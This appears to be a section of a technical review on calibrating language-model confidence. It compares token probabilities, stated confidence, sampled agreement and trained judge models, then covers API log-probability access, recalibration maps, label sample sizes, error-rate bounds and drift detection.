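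*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* fitted a temperature of 47.9 to a model's stated confidence on medical questions. This compressed values between 0.5 and 1.0 to between about 0.50 and 0.62, but rejecting the least confident answers would still avoid exactly the same errors.

Once both signals are well calibrated, the one that ranks answers better is therefore usually more useful. The exception is when one signal is better at finding a few very risky cases and the other is better over the whole range. The signal with the higher overall AUROC can then be the wrong choice, so it is better to compare the two at the threshold that matters to the user.

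A confidence estimator can also get a high AUROC without evaluating the answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated an estimator based only on the difficulty of each question. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a signal would help a user decide which questions to send to an expert, but it could not help them choose between two answers to the same question. Most of the 10 methods the paper tested on 11 language models gave similar confidence to answers with different meanings.

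There is little evidence on how the two signals rank answers from the same current model. According to Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, Kumaran found that stated confidence was better at predicting whether a model would later give or withhold its answer than whether the answer was right. The calibrated token probabilities tracked correctness. This favours token probabilities for finding errors, but Kumaran's models answered without a separate reasoning phase, the setting where the probability of an answer token is most informative.

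### Why the studies disagree

Results vary even for one model on one set of questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured a token-based ECE on MMLU of 0.167 for the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B with the chat template and 0.118 without it, while Proskurina and colleagues measured only 0.059. Xiao and colleagues left the official version out of their experiments because its calibration was already decent. The prompt and the method of computing confidence can therefore matter as much as the tuning.

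Which signal is better calibrated also depends on the task. The tests that favour token probabilities mostly use multiple-choice questions, where each answer has a single wording and the model selects it with one token. Tian and colleagues used free-text answers. On the free-text questions of AmbigQA, Llama-3.3-70B's token-based confidence was also very poorly calibrated before fine-tuning, with a smoothed ECE of 0.543.

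Both signals do poorly on long answers. Müller and colleagues tested scientific and mathematical questions with average response lengths from 286 tokens for the easiest set to 2,403 for the hardest. Stated numbers were systematically miscalibrated, as was a method that combined token probabilities over the response. The gpt-oss models' stated numbers were somewhat better calibrated on the hardest questions. Only the agreement between repeated final answers was well calibrated.

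The signals can also move in opposite directions during a conversation. Tran found that after a single follow-up message from the user, the ECE of the stated numbers fell and the ECE of the answer's token probability rose, while P(True) stayed the same. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence dropped as the conversation went on, even when the model was only asked to answer again and its accuracy stayed flat. Such a drop can make an overconfident model look better calibrated even though it has no new information about its answer. Studies may therefore get different results depending on whether they ask for confidence with the answer or in a second turn.

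### Choosing a signal

Token probabilities are the better starting point when the API returns them and the answer is a single choice, such as a letter or a true/false verdict. On such tasks, they usually have lower calibration error before recalibration, and they can take many more values than stated numbers, which cluster at 90, 95 and 100. P(True) extends this approach to free-text answers but requires a second question. Its calibration still needs to be checked for each model. Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.655 on P(True) because it labelled almost any option true.

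The case for using stated numbers is stronger when the model reasons at length and the answer token's probability is always close to 1, or when the answer has many possible wordings. Stated numbers also work with any API. An AUROC near 0.5 is a good reason to reject them, but a poor ECE is not, since Platt scaling often corrects most of the calibration error.

When both signals are available, a user can fit a separate map to each and compare the Brier score or log loss on held-out cases. Because the two are only weakly correlated in many tuned models, it also makes sense to try a version of Platt scaling with both as inputs:

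q = sigmoid(a₁ × log-odds(token probability) + a₂ × log-odds(stated confidence) + b).

If one signal adds nothing to the other, its slope should be close to zero. If both slopes are clearly positive on enough data, combining the signals will probably rank answers better than using either one, so there is no need to choose between them.

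## Confidence signals that remain when an API hides the logits

A recalibration map for a commercial model can use only what the provider's API returns. Some APIs return log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of token probabilities, so −0.105 means a probability of 0.90. These are as good as logits for recalibration, since the two differ only by a constant that softmax cancels. But providers return log-probabilities for only a few tokens at each position, and for many of their newest models they return none.

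### What the providers return in late 2026

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that developers can request log-probabilities only when the reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it replies, is "none". The two most capable models on the page, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, don't offer "none". In xAI's *Chat Completions*, access depends on the model version. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* covers only a layer that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, not Anthropic's own interface.

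The clearest statement about Google's models comes from its developer forum. In the thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user, J_Kvt, asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities. Someone replied that this was intended for all 3.x models, but the forum does not show whether that person works for Google.

| Provider | Date | Models that return log-probabilities | Alternatives per token | Models that do not |
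|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 November 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning off | Not stated | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, and the others when they reason |
| xAI | 24 October 2026 | Models before Grok 4.20 | Up to 8 | Grok 4.20 and newer |
| Anthropic (compatibility layer) | 23 October 2026 | None | None | All Claude models |
| Google (forum) | 26 August 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Up to 20 in July 2025 | Gemini 3.x |

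Access to token log probabilities can end without warning. Google introduced them on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). In April 2026, users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that requests for them had begun to fail on two Gemini 3 models from one day to the next.

Following the documented rules also doesn't guarantee that a request will return log-probabilities. In tests that users posted by May 2026 in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives per token, but GPT-5.2 gave a server error whenever the request asked for two or more. One user later got 20 from GPT-5.4, but the same request to GPT-5.4 mini failed. Another report, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes empty lists whenever the model had to reply in a fixed data format, which many agents need. xAI and Anthropic ignore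 requests for log-probabilities without raising an error, so a program should check that the reply contains them.

### Which maps remain possible

Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware can get every logit and use any of the maps, but server software may return less by default. According to a forum answer in *Add scores output from TGI*, Hugging Face's text-generation server normally returns only the most likely tokens at each step.

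The top few log-probabilities are enough for every calibration map that takes a single score: one-score temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning. Temperature scaling over all the options also needs the probabilities of the rejected options, some of which the API may not return. Suppose an API returns five tokens for a multiple-choice answer: "A" at 0.90, "B" at 0.06, "The" at 0.02, "C" at 0.01 and "I" at 0.005. "D" is missing, so its probability is at most 0.005. The renormalized probability of "A" is then between 0.923 and 0.928, which is precise enough. With a calibration temperature of 2, the range widens to 0.70–0.73, because flattening the distribution increases the smallest probabilities by the largest factor.

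If the API returns only the log-probability of the token the model wrote, the user can't renormalize over the options but can still recalibrate the raw probability with a one-score map. If the API returns only text, the same maps work on any number the user can derive from it. Temperature scaling over all the options then requires either a stated probability for each option or enough repeated samples to estimate those probabilities.

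### Testing the substitutes on the same answers

Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, compared several substitutes for the logits on 1,953 answers from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B. The questions came from 20 benchmarks, nine text-only and eleven with images. Their own method, also called Pinocchio, is a small model they trained to judge whether another model's answer is right. The table shows their results, with the expected calibration error (ECE) in the last column.

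| Signal | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, raw | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated number, Platt | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| Stated number, isotonic | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| Response length | 0.566 | 0.237 | 0.028 |
| Stated number and length | 0.649 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge, untrained | 0.532 | 0.257 | 0.110 |
| Agreement with samples from another model (text questions only) | 0.466 | 0.340 | 0.266 |
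| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

About 52% of the answers were right, so a constant confidence of 0.52 would have a Brier score of 0.249. Platt scaling removed most of the stated numbers' calibration error, but their Brier score of 0.232 was only slightly better than the constant's. Response length did nearly as well as the stated numbers.

Isotonic regression raised the AUROC from 0.610 to 0.644. This result needs some caution because the rise is large for a method that can raise the AUROC only by creating ties. Nearly all of the rise came from Qwen3.5, whose AUROC went from 0.569 to 0.659. This could happen if many right answers had very low stated numbers, perhaps because the program misread some replies, but the paper does not discuss it.

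Models that reason before answering don't necessarily state more informative numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three open reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and the numbers were also high on wrong answers. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for calibrated numbers. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not improve. They explain this with the formula for how the training changes the logit η_i of a confidence value i:

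∂J/∂η_i = π_i × (u_i − J),

where π_i is the probability that the model states that value, u_i is the expected reward for it and J is the average reward. If the model almost never states 30%, π_i is close to zero and the training hardly changes how often it does so, even when 30% would earn the highest reward.

### Sampled frequency

Repeated sampling recovers some of what the API hides. With ten samples (n = 10), the share that agrees with an answer can take only eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Its standard error is

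√(p(1 − p) / n),

which is 0.13 for ten samples if the true share p is 0.8. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

Estimating confidence by asking the same question ten times is too coarse for rare answers. Suppose a user asks ten times whether a shell command will delete needed files, and the model would say yes 1% of the time. All ten replies will be "no" in 90% of cases. Measuring that 1% with a standard error of half a percentage point would take about 400 samples.

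Like a stated 0% or 100%, a frequency of 0 or 1 needs an adjustment before temperature or Platt scaling. A common choice is (k + 0.5) / (n + 1) for k matching replies out of n, which turns ten out of ten into 0.955. The recalibration map also depends on the number of samples. An answer that the model gives 90% of the time is unanimous in 35% of sets of ten but in only 1.5% of sets of forty. Unanimity is therefore stronger evidence of consistency with forty samples, and a map fitted to sets of ten would be wrong for sets of forty.

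The cost grows with the number of samples, n. xAI can return several replies to one request but charges for the tokens in all of them. Anthropic's compatibility layer allows only one reply per request. Users often can't control how much the samples vary. OpenAI tells them to remove the sampling temperature from requests when the model reasons, and according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, that mode accepts the setting but ignores it.

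More samples don't help when a model keeps making the same mistake. A model that has learned a wrong date may give it in all ten samples, for a frequency of 1. Hayes and colleagues tested this on 700 hard text questions, of which Llama-3.1-8B answered about 21% correctly. With ten samples per question, agreement between responses had an AUROC of 0.477. Semantic entropy, a related measure that groups responses by meaning and calculates how spread out they are across the groups, had an AUROC of 0.476 with ten samples, 0.486 with twenty and 0.477 with forty. On TriviaQA, which has short factual questions, semantic entropy reached 0.740.

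Hayes and colleagues blame both repeated errors and the program that compared meanings, which was trained on short sentence pairs and handled long reasoning badly. The program may account for much of the problem. Müller and colleagues found that agreement between final answers was well calibrated even when responses were long, so it seems better to extract the final answers and compare only those.

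The results for single benchmarks are much less certain. On BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.352, which Hayes and colleagues interpret as a reversed ranking. But Llama answered only three of the 100 questions correctly, so the standard error of a chance-level AUROC is about 0.17.

Access to the logits would not have solved the problem on these questions. Llama's average token log-probability had an AUROC of 0.413, and the lowest log-probability in the response had an AUROC of 0.447. A user who can see only text may therefore lose little on long, hard questions, although the loss is probably larger on multiple-choice questions that the model answers directly.

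### A second model as a substitute

A second, open model can help estimate whether the first model's answer is right. We can have it answer the same question and use its own uncertainty as the estimate, or have it read the first model's answer and judge it.

Hayes and colleagues tried the first approach by drawing five samples per question from Qwen3-VL-8B and counting how many matched the larger model's answer. The AUROC was 0.466, slightly worse than chance. This was a weak test of the idea because they required an exact text match after minor clean-up, and long answers would almost never match exactly. The approach also has a more basic limit, since a question that confuses a small model may be easy for a large one.

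In the second approach, GPT-5-mini estimated the probability that each answer was right, without any special training, and its estimates had an AUROC of 0.532. However, it was given only the first 800 characters of each response, so it would have missed any final answer that came later. A better judge could improve on this result. For example, the documentation allows GPT-6 Astra to write the answer and GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning off, to judge whether it is right. Luna's log-probabilities for "True" and "False" would give a P(True) score, which would still need testing and its own calibration map.

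### How Pinocchio works

To train a judge called Pinocchio, Hayes and colleagues collected 32,419 responses from seven models, labelled each one right or wrong, and fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on them. The prompt gives the names of the benchmark and the answering model, followed by the question and the answer. The judge chooses between (i) for wrong and (ii) for right. Its confidence has the same form as P(True), but the logits come from the judge, so the method doesn't need the answering model's logits. Each estimate takes about a tenth of a second on one graphics processor. A version with 0.8 billion parameters did about as well on text. According to Hayes and colleagues, the earlier method APRICOT (2024) also trained a separate model to judge answers, but for one answering model at a time.

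Pinocchio has by far the best AUROC and Brier score in the table, but its scores still need recalibration because its ECE of 0.107 is three times that of the stated numbers after Platt scaling. The need is greater for new models. On four open models absent from its training data, its AUROC was 0.810 but its ECE was 0.259. Platt scaling on 100 labelled answers reduced the ECE to 0.076, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.058.

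Across 13 models absent from training, the average AUROC was 0.814, including 0.804 for GPT-6 Astra. The mix of training models mattered a lot. A judge trained on answers from four strong models averaged only 0.649 on the 11 unseen models in this comparison. Adding answers from GPT-5-mini raised the average to 0.778, and adding two more models raised it to 0.814.

The comparison with the other signals is less fair than it looks, because only Pinocchio received the name of the benchmark. The benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, from 17% right answers on Humanity's Last Exam to 88% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. Giving every answer the accuracy of its benchmark as its confidence, without reading the question or the answer, yields an AUROC of about 0.75 and a Brier score of 0.203. Both are better than those of every other signal in the table except Pinocchio. (These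 figures use accuracies from the same answers, which flatters them slightly.)

Pinocchio does add something beyond this. Removing the names of the benchmark and the model lowered its AUROC from 0.863 to 0.813, though it could still have identified some benchmarks from their questions. Hayes and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, using 397 questions that some models got right and others got wrong. The AUROC within questions was 0.726, whereas a signal based only on difficulty, like the one Xia and colleagues simulated, would score 0.5. Pinocchio's scores therefore depend on the answers, but a good part of its overall AUROC comes from distinguishing hard questions from easy ones.

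Its results also varied between benchmarks. The AUROC was 0.958 on LiveBench, 0.653 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.557 on the questions with images from Humanity's Last Exam. None of the benchmarks involved an agent acting on a real computer, where an action may be dangerous because of a disk layout that the judge cannot see.

### Combining signals in one regression

An increasing map of one score cannot improve its ranking, so a user who wants a better ranking needs another signal. Logistic regression extends two-input Platt scaling to any number of inputs. It gives each input its own slope and applies the sigmoid function to the weighted sum. The inputs can be the log-odds of the stated number, the adjusted log-odds of the sampled frequency, the log-odds of a judge's score and the logarithm of the response length.

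Suppose the slopes are 0.4 for the stated number and 0.8 for the answer's frequency in ten samples, with an intercept of −0.5. One answer has a stated confidence of 90%, but five of the ten samples agree with it. Another has a stated confidence of 80%, and all ten samples agree with it.

| Stated number | Samples that agree | Weighted sum | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | 0.4 × 2.20 + 0.8 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.38 | 0.59 |
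| 80% | 10 of 10 | 0.4 × 1.39 + 0.8 × 3.04 − 0.5 = 2.49 | 0.92 |

Any increasing function of the stated number would rank the first answer above the second. The regression reverses the order because it uses information that the stated number lacks.

An added signal helps if it still separates right from wrong answers among those with the same value of the first signal. How much it helps depends on how strongly the two are correlated. Suppose both signals are normally distributed among the right answers and among the wrong ones, with the same variances and the same correlation r in both groups. Let z₁ and z₂ be the normal-curve values of their AUROCs, so that an AUROC of 0.70 gives z = 0.52. The best weighted sum then has

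z² = (z₁² + z₂² − 2r z₁z₂) / (1 − r²).

Two signals that each have an AUROC of 0.70 reach 0.77 together if their correlation is 0, 0.73 if it is 0.5, and only 0.705 if it is 0.9. Stated numbers from two slightly different prompts would probably have a correlation close to 0.9.

Hayes and colleagues' results for GPT-5-mini fit this formula. The stated number had an AUROC of 0.645 and response length 0.633. With a correlation of zero, the formula predicts 0.693 for the combination, which is what they measured. For GPT-5.2 it predicts 0.672, and they measured 0.658. For Qwen3.5, length alone was no better than chance, and the combination (0.656) did no better than isotonic regression on the stated number.

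The easiest signal to add may be the type of task. The regression gives each type its own intercept, which raises or lowers all the confidences for that type. The benchmark accuracies above show how much this can help when some types are much harder than others. For the shell agent, the types could be commands that read files, install software or delete something. These intercepts would not help rank one deletion against another, so the regression also needs a signal that differs between deletions.

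Each extra input adds a parameter, and some inputs cost money on every request. It makes sense to start with the stated number, the response length and the task type, which cost almost nothing, and then test whether adding sampled frequency or a judge lowers the log loss on held-out answers. If drawing ten samples per question barely changes the loss, the user can stop paying for them.

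## How many labelled cases are needed and when a fitted map stops working

The main work in fitting a recalibration map is labelling, because somebody usually has to check the answers. Khan and Misri report that their calculations on 1,065 answers took about 21 milliseconds, while collecting the labels took the afternoon. How many labels a user needs depends on the map and on whether a better average is enough or the user needs a limit on the error rate. Labels also go out of date when the model or its tasks change.

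### Sample size and the number of parameters

The effect of having too few labelled cases is easiest to see in histogram binning, because each bin's corrected value depends only on the cases in that bin. If a bin holds 20 cases and the true accuracy there is 0.80, the standard error of the observed accuracy is 0.09, so the corrected value could easily be 0.70 or 0.90. Ten such bins require 200 labels, and noise alone would still put the corrected values off by about 0.07 on average.

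Temperature scaling and Platt scaling use all 200 cases to estimate one or two parameters, so noise affects them much less. But both assume a curve of a particular shape, and if that shape is wrong, more labels won't correct it.

Khan and Misri measured this trade-off by limiting the number of labelled answers in each of their four groups of questions. They computed the expected calibration error (ECE) on held-out answers and averaged it across the groups. The table shows how many labels per group each map needed to cut the average ECE by at least 35%, from 0.143 to below 0.093.

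| Map | Free parameters | Labels per group |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 10 |
| Platt scaling | 2 | 20 |
| Histogram binning | 1 per bin (4 bins at this size) | 40 |
| Isotonic regression | Depends on the data | 80 |

Temperature scaling had an advantage here because it used the probabilities of all the options, while the other maps used only the confidence in the chosen answer. But it stopped improving early, and its error fell only from 0.089 with 10 labels per group to 0.078 with 320. Platt scaling overtook it at 40 labels per group and reached an error of 0.046 with 320.

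The first three rows fit a rough rule of ten cases per parameter. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a result that also fits. Its map adjusts the scores for the four options of MMLU questions using 20 parameters, a 4×4 matrix of slopes and four intercepts. The map overfitted with 50 cases and became stable with 150 to 200. For one of the three models, ECE was lowest with 200 cases (0.042) and rose to 0.065 with 300. The paper attributes this rise to the smaller test set, but the test set only shrank from 800 to 700 questions, so chance in which cases were chosen seems a more likely cause.

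### Why 50 cases often help

In the mathematics study by Ma and colleagues, 50 randomly chosen questions were enough to substantially improve the calibration of Llama-3.1-8B's answer tokens. The model needed fewer calibration questions on GSMHard, the hardest set, than on GSM8K or SVAMP.

Ma and colleagues attribute this to the number of errors in the sample. Llama was right on 82% of GSM8K, so a sample of 50 questions contains about nine wrong answers, too few to show how overconfident the model is. It was right on 35% of GSMHard, so a sample of the same size contains about 32 wrong answers.

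The size of the original error probably matters too. With 50 cases, the standard error of the accuracy is 0.05 on GSM8K and 0.07 on GSMHard, so the estimate is noisier on the harder set. But the raw ECE was 0.166 on GSM8K and 0.622 on GSMHard, and even a rough correction removes most of an error of 0.6. On SVAMP, by contrast, Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of 97.2% and an ECE of only 0.028, close to the standard error of 0.023 that 50 cases would give. In about a quarter of such samples, all 50 answers would be right, and isotonic regression would then map every confidence to 1.

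Ma and colleagues suggest choosing calibration questions so that more of the answers are wrong. This lowers the accuracy in the sample, so the fit has to correct for it. For example, keeping every wrong answer but only one in four right ones makes the fitted odds of being right a quarter of what they should be, and adding log(4), or 1.39, to the Platt scaling intercept corrects this. The method also saves no labelling, because someone has to check the answers to find the wrong ones. Choosing more answers with low raw confidence does save labelling, and it needs no such correction because the accuracy at each confidence level stays the same.

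Wu and colleagues varied the sample size for isotonic regression on stated numbers. They used GPT-oss-120B and the factual questions of SimpleQA, with 1,000 test questions each time. Before correction, the ECE was 0.642 and the behavioral alignment score (BAS) was −0.66, on a scale where ignoring every answer scores zero.

| Calibration questions | ECE | BAS |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.239 | −0.072 |
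| 25 | 0.137 | −0.016 |
| 50 | 0.063 | 0.000 |
| 100 | 0.093 | −0.005 |
| 250 | 0.067 | 0.000 |
| 500 | 0.060 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.060 | 0.000 |

A map fitted on 50 labelled questions did as well as one fitted on 1,000, but this was partly luck, because a map fitted on 100 did worse. The model answered about 12% of SimpleQA correctly, so the accuracy in a sample of 100 has a standard error of 0.03, which is as large as the difference between the rows for 50 and 100 questions.

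The ECE also stayed at 0.060 when the calibration set grew from 500 to 1,000 questions. Chance differences between two random sets of 1,000 questions would produce an ECE of only about 0.02, so the calibration and test questions may have differed in a way that more labels of the same kind would not fix.

About 50 labels are enough to remove gross overconfidence. Platt scaling is safer with a few hundred if the model is already close to calibrated, and isotonic regression needs more.

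### A limit on the error rate

ECE is an average over all answers, but someone who accepts answers above a threshold without checking them needs to know how often those answers are wrong. Choosing the lowest threshold at which the labelled answers meet a target error rate tends to pick one that passed by luck. Khan and Misri tried this method with a target of 10%, after fitting a temperature to each group. On average, 10.5% of the new answers that passed the threshold were wrong, and the error rate exceeded the target in all ten random divisions of the data. The threshold accepted 46.3% of new answers.

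The Clopper–Pearson bound allows for this luck. Suppose k of n accepted answers in the calibration set are wrong. The upper bound U on the true error rate is the solution of

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i) × Uⁱ × (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of n answers. The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true rate is U. With δ = 0.05, any rate above U would make a result this good happen less than 5% of the time.

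Suppose 10 of 100 accepted answers are wrong. If the true error rate were 20%, a sample of 100 would contain 10 or fewer errors only 0.6% of the time, so a rate that high is unlikely. The upper bound on the error rate is 16%, so the threshold meets a 20% limit.

This holds for one threshold fixed in advance. If a user tries 20 thresholds and keeps the best, it is more likely that one passes by chance. Shen therefore divides δ by the number of thresholds, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0025 for 20 thresholds. The bound in the example rises to 21%, and the threshold no longer passes.

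Shen applied this procedure to stated confidence, with 200 calibration questions for each of 22 combinations of model and question set. Only three combinations passed at a limit of 20% errors.

| Model | Questions | Test answers accepted | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

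No model passed at 10%, although several had an ECE of 0.03 or less after Platt scaling. Even with a single threshold that accepted all 200 answers, the upper bound on the error rate would be below 10% only if 12 or fewer answers (6%) were wrong. The best model was wrong on 8.2% of the ARC test questions. A model with an 8% error rate would need about 650 questions to have a 50% chance of passing. Accepting only the most confident answers lowers the error rate only if the stated numbers tend to be higher for correct answers, and it leaves fewer cases for calculating the bound. When 20 thresholds are tested, a threshold that accepts fewer than 57 calibration answers can't pass at 10%, even if all those answers are right.

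The certificate doesn't depend on how well the confidence is calibrated. Platt scaling kept the ranking of the answers, so Shen could use the same 200 questions both to fit the map and to choose the threshold. That argument fails for isotonic regression because it uses the outcomes to decide which scores to merge.

The guarantee covers the average error rate among accepted answers, so some types of question may still have a much higher rate. It can also fail in up to 5% of calibration samples, which allows for about one false certificate on average across 22 combinations. Its most important assumption is that later questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions.

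### Moving a map to other questions or another model

Ma and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption fails. They fitted maps to the answer tokens of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and applied them unchanged to a different question set or to the other model. The table shows the ECE, and its last column gives the result for a map fitted to the model and questions being tested.

| Fitted on | Applied to | No map | Borrowed isotonic map | Borrowed temperature | Own isotonic map |
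|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 | 0.064 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.056 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 | 0.077 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 | 0.019 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.019 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.824 | 0.056 |
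| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.113 | 0.295 | 0.077 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.304 | 0.064 |

Llama's isotonic map fitted on GSM8K lowered the ECE on GSMHard by 0.209, while the map fitted on GSMHard raised the ECE on GSM8K by 0.189. The difference in accuracy between the two datasets explains most of this. An isotonic map makes average confidence equal to accuracy on the questions used to fit it, and Llama's accuracy was about 82% on GSM8K and 35% on GSMHard. Its raw confidence on GSMHard averaged about 0.97, so the GSM8K map, which lowers confidence towards 0.82, reduces the overconfidence but leaves most of it. The GSMHard map lowers confidence on GSM8K towards 0.35, which makes the model badly underconfident.

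Using one model's temperature on another can fail completely. The temperature fitted on GSM8K was 3.90 for Qwen and 1.82 for Llama. With Qwen's temperature, Llama's ECE on GSM8K was 0.824, the same as its accuracy, so nearly all its corrected confidences must have been close to zero. This is probably because the temperature acts on the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. When it is too high, so much probability goes to the other tokens that almost none is left for the answer.

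The same fault can look like an improvement on hard questions. Applying the temperature fitted to Qwen on GSMHard to Llama cut Llama's ECE on that dataset from 0.622 to 0.304, because confidences near zero are less wrong when most answers are wrong. But the Brier score was 0.306, much worse than the 0.228 from giving every answer a confidence equal to Llama's accuracy.

Thresholds transfer badly between question sets too. Shen chose thresholds for five models on ARC-Challenge to keep the error rate to at most 20%, then applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Shen then fitted a temperature for each question set before transferring the thresholds. This reduced the excess for Gemma3-12B from 12.6 points to 0.9, but the share of answers accepted fell from 99.4% to 34.8%. For Llama3.1-8B the excess stayed at about 30 points, and the threshold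 for Gemma3-4B accepted no answers.

Smaller changes harm calibration less. Khan and Misri fitted temperatures on six of their seven question sets and tested them on the seventh. The average ECE across groups was 0.099, compared with 0.143 without a map and 0.073 when the fit used all seven sets. But calibration got worse on two of the seven sets.

### Separate maps for groups of questions

A single map fitted to all questions can also become inaccurate when the mix of questions changes. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer but is right on 90% of factual questions and 50% of calculations. If three quarters of the questions used to fit the map are factual, the map lowers 90% to 80%. If calculations later make up half of the questions, accuracy drops to 70% and the map's 80% is too high, even though the model hasn't changed. Separate maps for factual questions and calculations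 would give 90% and 50% with either mix.

Each group's map is fitted only to that group's labels, so eight groups need eight times as many labels as a single map for the same precision. Khan and Misri's smallest group had 25 answers, and the 95% interval for its temperature ran from 0.20 to 0.88. Finer groups might still be necessary, because within their largest group the model was underconfident by 0.22 on Japanese texts and overconfident by 0.15 on Arabic ones.

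A compromise is to move each group only part of the way from the common map to its own. If the true accuracies of groups typically differ from the overall accuracy p by d, the best weight for the estimate from a group's own n cases is roughly

d² / (d² + p(1 − p)/n).

With d = 0.10 and p = 0.80, the weight is 0.56 for a group of 20 cases and 0.93 for a group of 200. In Platt scaling, giving all groups the same slope and penalizing intercepts far from the common one can have a similar effect.

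For code revisions, Lin and colleagues used an algorithm to cluster cases with similar code and similar raw confidence, and fitted a separate Platt map to each cluster. They had between 1,615 and 1,917 training cases per task and tried minimum cluster sizes from 50 to 150. Cases that fitted no cluster either received the common map or kept their raw confidence. The separate maps helped most on changes requested by code reviewers and less on bug and security fixes. The reported gains may be somewhat too high because they come from the cluster settings that gave the best calibration results.

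Their results for a single map also show that a large calibration set isn't enough. For Llama-3.1-70B, with the lowest token probability as the score and an exact match as the criterion, Platt scaling left an ECE of 0.04 on bug fixes but 0.17 on reviewers' requests. Both maps used 1,917 cases. The bug fixes for training and testing came from the same benchmark, while the reviewers' requests came from two different collections, and the researchers had also used a model to rewrite the test cases. These mismatches between training and test data probably explain much of the difference in ECE.

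Forming groups doesn't always require labelling every case by hand. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that groups examples by yes-or-no attributes that the language model itself assigns.

A user who only wants to accept or reject answers may not need separate maps. Using uncorrected confidences and one threshold for all groups, Khan and Misri could accept only 6.9% of answers at their 10% target. Setting a separate threshold for each group raised this to 45.4%, almost the share they could accept after fitting the temperatures.

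### What has to stay the same

A fitted map applies to the whole procedure that produces the confidence scores, so changing any part of that procedure can make the map wrong.

- A new model version can reverse the correction. Khan and Misri's released version of Laya was underconfident on questions with three to five options and needed a temperature of 0.75. The versions they had retrained needed temperatures between 1.03 and 2.08.
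- A new prompt can change how confident the model sounds. Shen reworded the prompt for three models and still found severe overconfidence, which recalibration reduced to an ECE of at most 0.09. This shows that the method works with both prompts, but not that one map would suit both.
- A new scale changes which numbers the model prefers. Dividing 18 out of 20 by 20 gives 0.90, but the model may not be right as often when it states 18 out of 20 as when it states 90 out of 100.
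- A new parser, the program that extracts the answer and the number from the reply, can change which answers have a score. For Llama3.2-1B, only 27.7% of replies followed Shen's format strictly, while a more lenient parser helped to recover usable confidence from 71.6%.
- A new mix of tasks changes the accuracy behind each score, as in the example with factual questions and calculations.

A fitted map can also work less well when the formatting of the inputs changes. When Khan and Misri put their texts in capital letters, accuracy fell from 68% to 50% and the average ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.260. A map fitted on the normal texts reduced that ECE to 0.169, and one fitted on the capitalized texts reduced it to 0.116.

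### Detecting drift and refitting

Even if the user changes nothing, the questions can change over time. Khan and Misri cite a 2026 study by Santillana in which a triage model's ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.40 because of such a change.

Without any labels, a user can track the average raw confidence, the share of replies at each common confidence value, the share that the parser can't read, and the mix of tasks. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to check the map. But accuracy can fall while all of them stay the same, so the user also needs a steady supply of new labels.

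These labels should come from a random sample that includes accepted answers. If people check only low-confidence answers, they won't notice if the accepted ones get worse.

A simple test compares the number of right answers with the number the map predicts. If the corrected confidences are q₁ to qₙ, then

z = (Σ qᵢ − number of right answers) / √(Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)).

Suppose 100 new answers each have a corrected confidence of 0.80. The map predicts 80 right answers, with a standard deviation of 4. If only 70 are right, the shortfall is 2.5 standard deviations (z = 2.5). If the map still fits, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 1% of the time. Detecting smaller changes takes more labelled answers. With about 250, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% would push z above 2 only about half the time. A user who tests every week and reacts whenever z is above 2 or below −2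 can expect two or three false alarms a year.

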